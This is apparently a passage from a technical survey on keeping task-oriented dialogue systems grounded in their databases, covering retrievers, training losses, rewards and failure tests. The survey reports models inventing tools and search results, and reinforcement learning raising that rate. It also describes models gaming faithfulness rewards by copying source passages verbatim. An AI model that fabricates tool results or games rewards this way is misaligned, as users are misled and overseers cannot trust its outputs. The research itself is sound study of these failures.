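The corpora do not record which row supports each reply, so the researchers trained the retriever in two ways. In distant supervision, a program guesses the row by counting how many of its values appear anywhere in the dialogue. For the gas station dialogue, Valero's row has four matches: its name, its address, "gas station" and "road block nearby". A café's row has only one match, "road block nearby". Every turn in the dialogue gets the same label, so some labels will be wrong if the driver asks about one place and then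 another.

The other method trains this retriever further, together with the response generator, so that the human assistant's wording also influences which row the retriever picks. Choosing a single row has no useful gradient, so the researchers used Gumbel-Softmax, the approximation that Cholakov and Kolev later applied to generated responses.

These are the results for navigation:

| Model | Consistent replies | Correctness, out of 5 |
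|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq | 38.1% | 4.29 |
| DSR | 70.3% | 4.59 |
| KB-Retriever, distant supervision | 65.8% | 4.53 |
| KB-Retriever, trained with the generator | 72.1% | 4.64 |

A reply with several values counts as consistent only if all of them belong to the row that the matching program labelled. A reply that accurately describes the wrong row therefore fails, which probably explains why a system that copies from one row scores well below 100%.

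KB-Retriever is far more consistent than Mem2Seq. But DSR, which attends to the whole table, scores within two points of the better version of KB-Retriever and above the other version, so the experiment is weak evidence that restricting the model to one row helps.

The researchers also checked how often one row contains every value in a reply. The share was 95% for navigation, 90% for the CamRest676 restaurant dialogues and 80% for weather. By this test, most of the weather exceptions had no supporting row at all. For example, the assistant might say that it isn't rainy when the table lists "sunny". That reply is grounded, but the model has to infer it and can't simply copy it from the table.

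### Telling Alex from Ana

CDNet, which Raghu and colleagues introduced along with multiset entity F1, gives every record a weight instead of picking one. They had found that GLMP represented values of the same type, such as people's names, with very similar vectors, which makes one person's appointment hard to distinguish from another's. They suggest that the vectors are similar because the names appear in similar contexts.

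CDNet scores record $m$ by comparing each word $w$ in the conversation $H$ with each value $v$ in the record:

$$s_m = \sum_{w \in H}\ \sum_{v \in m} \cos(w, v), \qquad d_m = \frac{\exp(s_m)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

The cosine similarity, $\cos$, is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When CDNet copies a value, it multiplies the record's weight $d_m$ by two other attention weights, one for the record and one for the column.

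Suppose a driver asks about dinner with Alex, and the calendar has three records. Assume that identical words have a similarity of 1 and that all other pairs except Alex and Ana have a similarity of 0. The weights then depend on how similar the vectors for Alex and Ana are:

| Record | Score at similarity 0.9 | Weight | Score at similarity 0 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with Alex, 1st Feb, 10am | 2.0 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
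| Dinner with Ana, 8th Feb, 7pm | 1.9 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Dentist, 7th Feb, 2pm | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.09 |

At a similarity of 0.9, CDNet gives Ana's dinner almost as much weight as Alex's and could easily copy the wrong time. The entity constraint loss pushes the names apart by adding up the similarities between all pairs of values of the same type:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ec} = \sum_{(a,b)} \cos(a, b)$$

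The loss could push the similarity down to −1 if there were only two names, but the average similarity among $n$ names cannot go below $-1/(n-1)$, which is about −0.02 for 50 names. In a calendar with many people, the lowest average similarity CDNet can achieve is therefore about 0.

The distillation loss trains the record weights. A program counts how often each record's values occur in the conversation and the correct reply, then divides by the total to get target weights $d_m^*$:

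$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\sum_m d_m^* \log d_m$$

If the reply is "Dinner with Alex is at 10am on 1st Feb", Alex's record has six matches, two in the question and four in the reply. Ana's has two, because "dinner" occurs twice, and the dentist's has none. The targets are therefore 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The loss is 0.74 when Alex and Ana have a similarity of 0.9, and 0.66 when their similarity is 0.

In this example the distillation loss is lowest at a similarity of about 0.03, so it pushes the two names apart even without the constraint loss. The constraint loss goes further by separating every pair of names in a table, including the names of people no driver asks about.

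Raghu and colleagues tested variants of CDNet on multiset F1, which counts repeated values:

| Version | CamRest676 | In-car dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Full CDNet | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Without the constraint loss | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| With a record score like GLMP's | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| With attention to each value, as in DSR | 62.0 | 59.4 |

The constraint loss added 3.0 points on the restaurant data, CamRest676, but only 0.7 on the in-car data, which include the calendar. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because CamRest676 has only about 135 test dialogues and Raghu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The way CDNet scores records seems to matter more than the constraint loss. Raghu and colleagues did not test CDNet with only the distillation loss removed, so the contribution of that loss is unknown.

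The judges who rated CDNet's MultiWOZ responses also gave its in-car responses 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for the next best system. These ratings are better evidence than F1 that drivers would get the right information, because the judges could see the database.

CDNet's record score also doesn't depend on the order of the conversation. If a driver asks about dinner with Ana and then about dinner with Alex, both dinner records score 3, because the driver has said "dinner" twice and each name once. CDNet must then use its other attention weights to choose between them.

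### Larger tables, new values and counting

In the usual MultiWOZ test for these models, any of the seven records supplied with a dialogue would satisfy the user, so it is a weak test of whether a model can find a suitable one.

*Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog* describes a harder test, in which every dialogue shares one table combining all the small ones. Entity F1 fell from 38.7 to 31.4 for CDNet and from 35.1 to 27.3 for DF-Net, another copying model. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Generation Alignment for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue System*, count only 223 records in the combined table, so a national booking service would be much harder to handle.

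Models also make more errors on values they didn't see in training. On full bAbI dialogues, GLMP got 99.2% of replies right when it had seen the restaurants' details in training and 92.0% when it hadn't. The share of dialogues it completed fell from 88.5% to 21.7%. Each dialogue has about 18 system replies, and at 92% accuracy the chance of getting all 18 right is about 22%. Mem2Seq completed 2.3% of the dialogues with unfamiliar values.

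CDNet's constraint loss would not help much here, because it separates only values that appear in the training tables. If someone called Anna joins the company later, training will not have separated her name from Ana.

A copy pointer cannot count records. In Raghu and colleagues' example of the driver with two 11am appointments, the human assistant says that there are two, then gives the day and time of each. KB-Retriever could not copy the details of both appointments, because it keeps only one row. CDNet could, but it has to generate the word "two" as ordinary text, because no cell contains it. The record weights do not help, because they add up to 1 however many records match, even if none do. Wu and colleagues likewise found that GLMP made mistakes when a driver had more than one doctor's appointment.

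### Training a retriever without labels

Since 2023, several research groups have separated finding the records from writing the reply. MAKER, the system in *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval*, is the best-documented example. It uses BERT, a pre-trained model, to turn the conversation and each record into vectors, then scores each record by the dot product of its vector and the conversation's. A T5 model then receives the highest-scoring records and writes the reply.

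MAKER learns which records to retrieve from T5's attention. When T5 learns to reproduce a reply containing "Taberna" and "centre", MAKER measures how much attention those words pay to each retrieved record. It converts these amounts into a distribution $\mathbf{c}$ and trains the retriever's distribution $\mathbf{s}$ to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{s} \,\|\, \mathbf{c})$$

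$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. Another loss trains MAKER to remove unnecessary columns. A column is labelled as necessary if any of its values appears in the conversation or the reply, much like the labels for GLMP's global pointer. Training begins with only T5 and the column selector, because an untrained generator's attention would be a poor training signal.

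| Version of MAKER, with T5-base | Seven records per dialogue, entity F1 | Combined table, entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.68 | 50.87 |
| Without learning from attention | 51.05 | 48.28 |
| Without column selection | 51.76 | 48.55 |

MAKER lost 2.8 points on the larger table, compared with 7.3 for CDNet. Its higher overall scores are partly due to T5, a much stronger generator than CDNet's small recurrent network. In the ablation, where the generator stays the same, each training signal accounted for about 2 to 3 points.

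Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dual-Feedback Knowledge Retrieval for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, compared several signals using the same architecture. Instead of attention, their method uses the probability that the generator assigns to the clerk's reply when given each record. They also use negative feedback, collecting bad replies that the generator gave a high probability and training the retriever not to favour the records that made those replies likely.

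A third signal is marginal likelihood, which Shen and colleagues used in their system, MK-TOD. It treats the correct record $e$ as unknown and adds up the possibilities:

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_e q(e \mid c)\; p(r \mid c, e)$$

Suppose the retriever gives Taberna and Espana a retrieval probability $q$ of 0.5 each. The clerk's reply recommends Taberna, and the generator gives that reply a probability of 0.08 with Taberna's record and 0.02 with Espana's. Multiplying by $q$ gives 0.04 and 0.01, so Taberna's record accounts for 80% of the total, and training raises its retrieval probability from 50% towards 80%. But a reply such as "What day would you like the booking for?" should be about equally likely with either record, so training on it barely changes the retrieval probabilities.

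Shi and colleagues report the following results on the combined MultiWOZ table. Recall is the share of the correct values found in the top seven records.

| How the retriever learns | Recall | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training alongside the generator | 83.5% | 48.1 |
| Marginal likelihood | 84.2% | 49.3 |
| Generator's attention | 85.7% | 49.4 |
| Probability of the clerk's reply | 88.0% | 50.3 |
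| Probability of the reply, with negative feedback | 91.0% | 51.6 |

Better retrieval goes with better replies in this table, but the relationship is weaker elsewhere. The MAKER paper tested the same generator with records from different retrievers. BM25, a standard keyword search, found only 26.3% of the entities in the replies, yet the generator reached an entity F1 of 45.6. Supplying each dialogue's original seven records raised it only to 51.5. Many values, such as "Spanish" and "centre", are probably available from the conversation, so a system can score reasonably well without the right record, which is a problem when entity F1 is used to measure grounding.

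The generator can also misuse good search results. Shen and colleagues found that two generators did worse with the correct set of records than with records from a weak retriever. They suspect that the retrieved records are too alike, and that training mostly rewards ordinary wording instead of the few words that distinguish one restaurant from another. They addressed this by labeling each record with its rank, the retriever's confidence and whether it has already come up in the conversation. With these labels, replies improved more consistently as retrieval improved.

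Such labels also help a model that developers cannot fine-tune. When Shen and colleagues added them to GPT-3.5's prompt, its entity F1 on the combined table rose from 30.3 to 32.0. T5-base scored over 50, but it had learned the clerks' habits in training, and entity F1 is higher when a model names the same places as the clerk. *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* similarly uses small trained models to supply hints to a prompted language model.

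*Entriever* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the problem of mixed records. In its example, a customer wants a cheap mobile plan with 1GB of data. A retriever that scores each value separately picks "1GB", "$8" and "20 minutes", although the cheapest plan with 1GB costs $18. Entriever scores whole sets of values, so it can pick 1GB, $18 and 60 minutes, which belong together. An ordinary retriever first proposes the most likely sets, since the number of possible sets doubles with each additional value.

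Unlike MAKER, Entriever learns from data in which people have marked the relevant knowledge. It retrieved exactly the relevant knowledge in 77.2% of turns in a Chinese mobile company's customer service dialogues and 78.5% in the in-car dialogues, compared with 73.2% and 74.7% for a strong retriever that scored values separately. When Cai and colleagues used Entriever to help train a full dialogue system, the success rate rose from 88.0% to 90.6% with equal amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. With nine times as much unlabelled data, it rose from 91.8% to 93.0%, and the improvement in the combined score was not statistically significant.

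Other recent systems still query the database explicitly. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) generates a dialogue state, queries the database with it, and bases its reply on the result. If the table has clear columns for food, area and price, a query returns every matching record and an exact count, which a retriever that returns only the top seven records can't guarantee. But one wrong slot value can exclude the right restaurant from the query's results, while a retriever that ranks records by similarity might include it.

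## Penalties and rewards for unsupported responses

A model can have Taberna's record in its input and still write that Taberna has a terrace when the record doesn't mention one. Training the model to produce better belief states or retrieve better records doesn't penalize that claim, and the ordinary response loss only compares the response with what the clerk wrote. Other objectives target the response directly, either by making unsupported responses less probable or by rewarding supported ones.

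### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training raises the probability of the tokens that people wrote. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for tokens the model should avoid. If the model gives such a token the probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log(1-p)$, which is 0.92 when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, add it to the usual loss with a weight $\alpha$:

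$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} - \alpha \sum_t \sum_{y_c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \beta(y_c) \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of tokens to penalise at position $t$, and $\beta$ can make some of them count more than others.

Take the ten training dialogues in which six clerks recommended El Olivo, which has closed, three recommended Taberna and one said that nothing matched. Treat each reply as a single choice, with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. If a developer penalises the six El Olivo replies instead of imitating them, the loss becomes

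$$-\big(6\log(1-q_1) + 3\log q_2 + \log q_3\big)$$

which is lowest at 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If the developer adds the penalty but also leaves the six replies in the ordinary loss, the best value of $q_1$ is 0.375, so the model still recommends a closed restaurant more than a third of the time.

Deleting the six replies would also bring $q_1$ to zero in this example. In a real network, the penalty could do more than deletion, because the model may have learned about El Olivo from other dialogues. Both methods require finding the unsupported replies first.

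Li, Roller and colleagues used a collection of sentence pairs from casual chat, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral or contradicts it. They trained their model in the ordinary way to produce the first two kinds and penalized it on every token of about 110,000 contradictions. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a sentence a lower probability.

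| Measure | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral sentences | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Neutral sentence more probable than a contradiction | 18% | 78% |
| Sentence that follows more probable than a contradiction | 72% | 96% |
| Perplexity on ordinary chat | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The ordinary model usually rated the contradiction as more likely than a neutral sentence, probably because contradictions reuse so many words from the sentence they contradict. In one example, a speaker has worked in real estate for 12 years. The ordinary model gave a sentence saying "fifteen years" a perplexity of 3.1, which made it slightly more likely than an accurate paraphrase, at 3.9. Unlikelihood training raised the false sentence's perplexity to 17.6 and barely changed the paraphrase's, which was 3.8. A task-oriented system that states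 a wrong price or departure time makes much the same kind of error.

These tests measure the probability of prepared sentences, so they don't show how often the model would contradict itself in its own replies. The gain was smaller with whole conversations as context, where the model gave the neutral sentence the higher probability in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%. The experiments also involved no database, and a developer using the method for bookings would need responses labelled as contradicting a record.

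### The same loss against repetition

Unlikelihood can also discourage repetition if $\mathcal{C}_t$ contains tokens from phrases the model has already used. In long answers to questions, Li, Roller and colleagues reduced the share of repeated word sequences from 61.7% to 5.5%. They also penalised copying from the context. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where the context includes the source passage, this cut the share of copied word sequences from 44.1% to 22.9%, compared with 16.0% for people. A booking system should copy addresses exactly, so this penalty could make its responses less grounded.

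AuGPT used unlikelihood only against repeated tokens. Kulhánek and colleagues compared versions with and without it:

| Measure | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success, simulated user | 60.1 | 59.3 |
| Correct bookings, simulated user | 85.7 | 90.8 |
| Inform, test set | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Success, test set | 67.3 | 66.9 |

The only sizeable difference is in bookings, where the version without the penalty does better. These results are not evidence about grounding, because the loss penalises only repetition and so does not penalise a response that mentions Casa Pilar once.

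### FaithDial's contrastive loss

Correcting the Wizard of Wikipedia replies for *FaithDial* also produced pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers to the same message, which are useful for training. In one dialogue, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The original reply was "I absolutely love to surf". The edited reply says that a bot can't surf, then uses the passage to explain what a surfer does. Dziri and colleagues told the workers to paraphrase the passage instead of copying it, and to admit ignorance when it didn't contain the answer.

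They used these pairs in an auxiliary loss called InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^+)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}$$

The vector $c$ represents the conversation and the passage, and $x^+$ represents the faithful reply. The sum covers that reply and up to eight unfaithful ones. The loss falls as the faithful reply's vector becomes more similar to $c$ than the unfaithful replies' vectors are. If the dot product with $c$ is 2 for the faithful reply and 0 for each of eight unfaithful ones, the loss is 0.73. If one unfaithful reply also scores 2, the loss rises to 1.08.

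Some of the unfaithful replies were the original human replies. To make the rest, Dziri and colleagues changed a verb or a name in the passage and had a model write a reply from the altered version. A developer could similarly change the price range in the restaurant Taberna's record from "cheap" to "moderate", generate a response from the altered record, and train the model to reject that response when given the original record. This negative sample is much harder to spot than a reply about taxis.

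Human judges rated 200 replies from each version of T5, scoring cooperativeness and originality of wording from 1 to 4.

| Training | Hallucinated | Cooperativeness | Originality of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogues | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 |
| Edited dialogues | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 |
| Edited dialogues and contrastive loss | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 |

The contrastive loss lowered the hallucination rate by 3.3 percentage points, or about seven replies in 200. Editing the data had ten times the effect. Dziri and colleagues report the reduction from the contrastive loss as statistically significant. All the other ratings improved too, so in this test the model did not become more faithful by being less helpful.

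An automatic classifier flagged 1.4% of the contrastive model's replies as unfaithful on the full test set, while people found hallucinations in 19.9% of the sample they checked. A penalty based on that classifier would probably miss most hallucinations.

### Control tokens, and replies that are faithful but useless

Another approach is to mark each training reply with tokens that describe it. One token indicates whether the reply avoids the first person, another how much it overlaps with the source, and a third whether the source entails it. When the system is in use, developers always supply the tokens for an objective, overlapping, entailed reply. The controlled model in the 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues was GPT-2 with these tokens. The audit sorted its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia as follows, with the small remainder too generic to judge:

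| Replies from | Hallucinated | Faithful and cooperative | Faithful but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| GPT-2 with control tokens | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

Hallucinations fell by 45.2 points, but useful, faithful replies rose by only 7.8. Most of the other replies became uncooperative, meaning they agreed with the passage but did not fit the conversation. Many copied large parts of the passage, and some copied all of it. Dziri and colleagues were not surprised, because the training explicitly favoured overlap with the passage.

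Any score that measures only whether the database supports a response can reward unhelpful answers, because a system can score well by reciting a record. For example, a user might ask whether Taberna can seat eight people and be told that it is a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre. The database supports that reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

Cleaner data did not solve the problem. When Dziri and colleagues trained T5 with control tokens on the edited *FaithDial* dialogues, the judges found hallucinations in 20.8% of replies, nearly as few as with the contrastive loss. But they rated cooperativeness at 2.55, compared with 3.63 for T5 without the tokens.

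### Rewarding the right slots

If researchers can count a system's errors, they might train it to reduce the count. But an error count, like a choice of word, has no useful gradient. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the sentences a model writes and making the choices that led to good scores more probable.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Slot-consistent NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Iterative Rectification Network*, apply this to the step that turns a list of slots into a sentence. Their network takes a draft with placeholders and rewrites it, copying some tokens and generating others. It repeats this until the placeholders match the list or it reaches a limit. The slot-consistency reward is

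$$r_{SC} = -|g(y) - g(x)|$$

where $g(x)$ is the set of slots in the list, $g(y)$ is the set in the sentence, and the bars count the slots that are in only one of the two. If the list has a name, food and price range, the draft "[name] serves [food] food in the [area]" scores −2, because it lacks the price range and adds an area. Li, Yao and colleagues combine this with a reward for fluent wording and one for making the edits that would turn the draft into the human sentence.

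With drafts from a simple retrieval system, the network had a slot error rate of 0.11% for restaurants and 0.35% for televisions, compared with 0.16% and 0.63% for the best earlier generator. For laptops, removing the slot reward raised the error rate from 0.29% to 0.75%. Some of the training drafts were real mistakes by generators, and others were human-written sentences whose slots nearly matched the list. Removing these near matches had a similar effect, raising the rate to 0.83%.

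The reward can miss unsupported claims, as one of their examples shows. A draft description of a television omits the audio system and adds a price that isn't in the list. The first revision removes the price, and the third adds the audio system, which brings the slot errors to zero. The finished sentence also calls the television "very nice", which nothing in the list supports, but the reward is unaffected because no placeholder is involved. The network also never consults a database, so neither the reward nor the slot error rate can detect a mistake in the list itself.

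### Reinforcement learning on documents

Recent studies apply rewards to general-purpose language models. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method called CANOE. They took facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each, which produced 10,000 questions with known answers and no human labelling. Some passages contained false facts so that the model had to answer from the passage rather than from memory. Similarly, a booking model has to give the address in its database when a restaurant has moved since the model's training data was collected.

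The model writes a long answer and then a short one. It can earn three rewards of one point each:

- The short answer exactly matches the known answer.
- The long answer contains enough information to answer the question. To check this, the software replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model again.
- The output has the required format.

Si and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less so. They compared CANOE with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and with an earlier method that trains on pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. These are the results for Llama-3 8B, one of the models they trained:

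| Training | Exact answers from counterfactual passages | News summaries judged fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% | 62.2% |
| Preference pairs | 66.3% | 65.2% |
| CANOE | 73.5% | 74.4% |

An automatic checker judged the summaries. The average quality rating GPT-4o gave to long outputs also rose, from 64.3 to 79.7, so the method did not obviously make them less useful. But when Si and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO on the short answers alone, the quality rating fell to 23.5. The model had learned to copy pieces of the passage instead of writing complete answers, much as GPT-2 did with control tokens.

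The reward for long answers can also miss unsupported claims, because it measures whether the necessary fact is present, not whether every other claim has support. For example, "Super Mario comes from Japan and has a brother called Luigi" would earn the full point even if the passage never mentioned Luigi, because the answer "Japan" is still easy to find.

### Preference pairs against invented tools

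Preference training needs no numerical reward, only pairs in which one response is better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting. Only the difference matters, so the better response can become less probable as long as the worse one falls further.

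Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used DPO on a model that invented tools. They gave it requests that required a tool it didn't have, such as one for looking up the current time in a village, and provided either no tools or only an irrelevant one. In a booking system, the equivalent failure would be making up a database search and its results.

When the needed tool was missing, the better response in each training pair admitted that the model couldn't help, and the worse one invented a tool and its output. Yin and colleagues added pairs in which the right tool was available and the worse response was a refusal to use it, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse even when it could help.

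| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning for reasoning with tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced tool invention far more than the instruction did, but the model lost about half of its gains on tool tasks and still invented tools more often than the original model. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. One round of preference training on a 7-billion-parameter model can't establish that, and CANOE's results on documents are evidence against it.

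The second row of the table shows a general risk of training with rewards. Reinforcement learning doubled the model's score on tool tasks but made it much less reliable when a tool was missing. Most of the harm seems to come from combining reinforcement learning with reasoning. When Yin and colleagues used the same reward but didn't have the model reason before acting, the hallucination rate without tools rose only to 41.4%.

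### A reward for each supported claim

The test closest to a booking system comes from customer support. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about a company's referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. The agent can search a small set of documents and look up customers' applications and offers.

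Human operators had answered thousands of such questions, but often from records that the agent couldn't access. Stoianov and colleagues had a GPT-5.2 agent split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and check them against the documents and records, and it verified 74.8%. An agent trained to imitate the operators would therefore learn to state facts it couldn't look up, just as a model trained on MultiWOZ learns to report that a restaurant is fully booked.

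Their reward keeps the operators' replies as a guide to what a customer needs to hear, but counts only the verified claims:

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c_{\text{eff}}) + r_{\text{ret}}\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\, w_{\text{traj}}$$

Precision, $p$, is the share of the agent's claims supported by what it retrieved. Coverage, $c_{\text{eff}}$, is the share of the operator's verified claims that it included, adjusted for whether the response addresses what the customer wanted. The term $r_{\text{ret}}$ is a small bonus for searching, and the two weights reduce the reward for breaking company rules or for writing at excessive length. The main part works out like this:

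| Response | $p$ | $c_{\text{eff}}$ | $p(0.3 + 0.7c_{\text{eff}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Supported, but half the needed claims are missing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Complete, but half its claims are unsupported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Supported, but beside the point | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The system that recites Taberna's record in response to every question would get 0.30, less than it would get for answering the question and adding a few unsupported details.

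Stoianov and colleagues tried simpler rewards first. The percentages below come from 500 real conversations held out from training. A GPT-5.5 judge identified the hallucinations, and "intent match" is the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need.

| Reward | Hallucinated answers | Intent match |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
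| Both, counting all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Both, counting verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Each change that reduced hallucinations also reduced intent match. The final reward led to fewer hallucinations than any of these changes and a better intent match than two of them. This was partly because professional assessors had reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and Stoianov and colleagues turned the assessors' common complaints into penalties.

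Qwen3.6-27B was trained with GRPO on 4,270 conversations. The main baseline was the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on filtered examples from GPT-5.5, which had drafted and checked each answer before sending it.

| Agent | Hallucinated answers | Intent match | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
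| Fine-tuned Qwen | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen with the final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The hallucination rate covers only conversations that the agent answered, so counts make the two agents easier to compare. The judge flagged about 41 of the fine-tuned agent's roughly 301 answers and about 38 of the rewarded agent's roughly 445. The rewarded agent answered far more customers while making roughly as many mistakes.

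The judge also counted violations of company rules, such as telling an invited friend about the inviter's bonus, as hallucinations. In an earlier version of the reward, a penalty for breaking rules lowered the hallucination rate from 26.7% to 17.2%, so some of the overall improvement comes from better rule-following rather than better grounding. On 207 questions that depended on the documents, giving the agent the correct text lowered its hallucination rate only from 8.3% to 8.2%, so poor search doesn't explain the remaining errors.

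The rewarded agent did better than the fine-tuned agent in a live trial, even though its intent match was nearly nine points lower. Over nine days, with about 3,800 customers for each agent, 84.4% of the rewarded agent's conversations closed without a human operator, compared with 82.2% of the fine-tuned agent's. Among the conversations that assessors reviewed, they found critical errors in 0.9% of the rewarded agent's and 3.1% of the fine-tuned agent's. Some conversations may have closed because the customer gave up, but in a later trial against the company's old scripted bot, customers who had the rewarded agent were less likely to get in touch again within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%).

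*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) provides some evidence from another customer-service model that rewarding a model for avoiding hallucinations reduces them. Removing this reward raised the hallucination rate to 27.7%, compared with 20.6% after removing the reward for dialogue quality and 23.6% after removing the reward for tool use.

### Tests with databases and tests with documents

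Few of these methods have faced a database, and the one tested on MultiWOZ doesn't use the database to decide what to penalise.

| Method | What training compares the response with | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood against contradictions | Labelled contradictions | Casual chat |
| AuGPT's repetition penalty | Its own earlier words | MultiWOZ, with a database |
| *FaithDial*'s contrastive loss | Unfaithful replies | Wikipedia passages |
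| Control tokens | The source passage | Documents |
| Slot-consistency reward | A list of slots | Lists of slots |
| CANOE | A known short answer | Documents |
| DPO against invented tools | A better or worse response | Requests with the necessary tool missing |
| Claim-level reward | Retrieved text and customer records | Support documents and customer records |

A restaurant system could adapt the claim-level reward with fairly little computation, because a program can compare a stated price, area or phone number with the record exactly. It would need a language model only for claims that fit no column, such as the one about the terrace. The clerks' replies in MultiWOZ could supply the coverage targets once the program had removed unsupported claims from them.

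## What models say when the database returns nothing or the wrong record

A developer can now build a booking system without any of these training losses. The usual starting point is an instruction-tuned language model, which its maker has already trained to follow written requests. The developer describes the database in the model's prompt, and the model looks things up through tool calls:

1. The prompt lists the functions the model may use, such as `find_restaurant(food, area, price_range)`.
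2. A user asks for cheap Spanish food in the north.
3. The model writes a call, `find_restaurant("Spanish", "north", "cheap")`.
4. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as text.
5. The model makes another call or writes its reply.

When the search succeeds, the model can copy the name and address from the record in its input. But Taberna, Espana and Beirut are all in the centre, so this search returns an empty list. The model then has nothing to copy, although the conversation otherwise resembles the many in which a clerk went on to recommend a restaurant. A timeout, unlike an empty list, doesn't indicate whether a suitable restaurant exists. If the search returns the wrong record, the model has a real name and address to copy, and the error can be detected only by comparing the record with the user's request.

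### Six models and four database results

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues deliberately created these situations to test open-weight versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired the first user message from dialogues in MultiWOZ and in SGD, a corpus covering 20 domains, with one of four database results. Each condition had 100 dialogues per corpus.

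| Condition | What the database returned | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A valid result | Report it |
| Empty | No matches | Say so and offer to relax a requirement |
| Wrong domain | Results of another kind, such as hotels for a restaurant request | Point out the mismatch and check with the user |
| API error | A timeout or server error | Apologise and ask the user to try again |

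Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues compare three prompts on their conference poster. The plain prompt gave no advice about failures. The simple instruction told the model not to hallucinate and to admit failures. The guided prompt set out a procedure for each value of a status field returned with the result, and included the rule "NEVER fabricate a booking reference, venue name, or confirmation detail".

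Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate on MultiWOZ was 30.5% with the plain prompt, 20.6% with the simple instruction and 15.3% with the guided prompt. The researchers describe these figures as shares of the turns in which the database failed, but the arithmetic works only if they also include the clean turns, where no model hallucinated. For example, Gemma-2's rate of 12.5% with the plain prompt would be 37.5 of the 300 failed turns, which is impossible, but it is exactly 50 of all 400. Averaging only the three failure conditions gives

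$$\frac{34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7}{3} = 40.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{26.3 + 20.8 + 14.2}{3} = 20.4\%$$

for the plain and guided prompts. The guided prompt still halves the rate, but the models invented something after about one failure in five even with its help.

| Failure | MultiWOZ, plain | MultiWOZ, simple | MultiWOZ, guided | SGD, plain | SGD, simple | SGD, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
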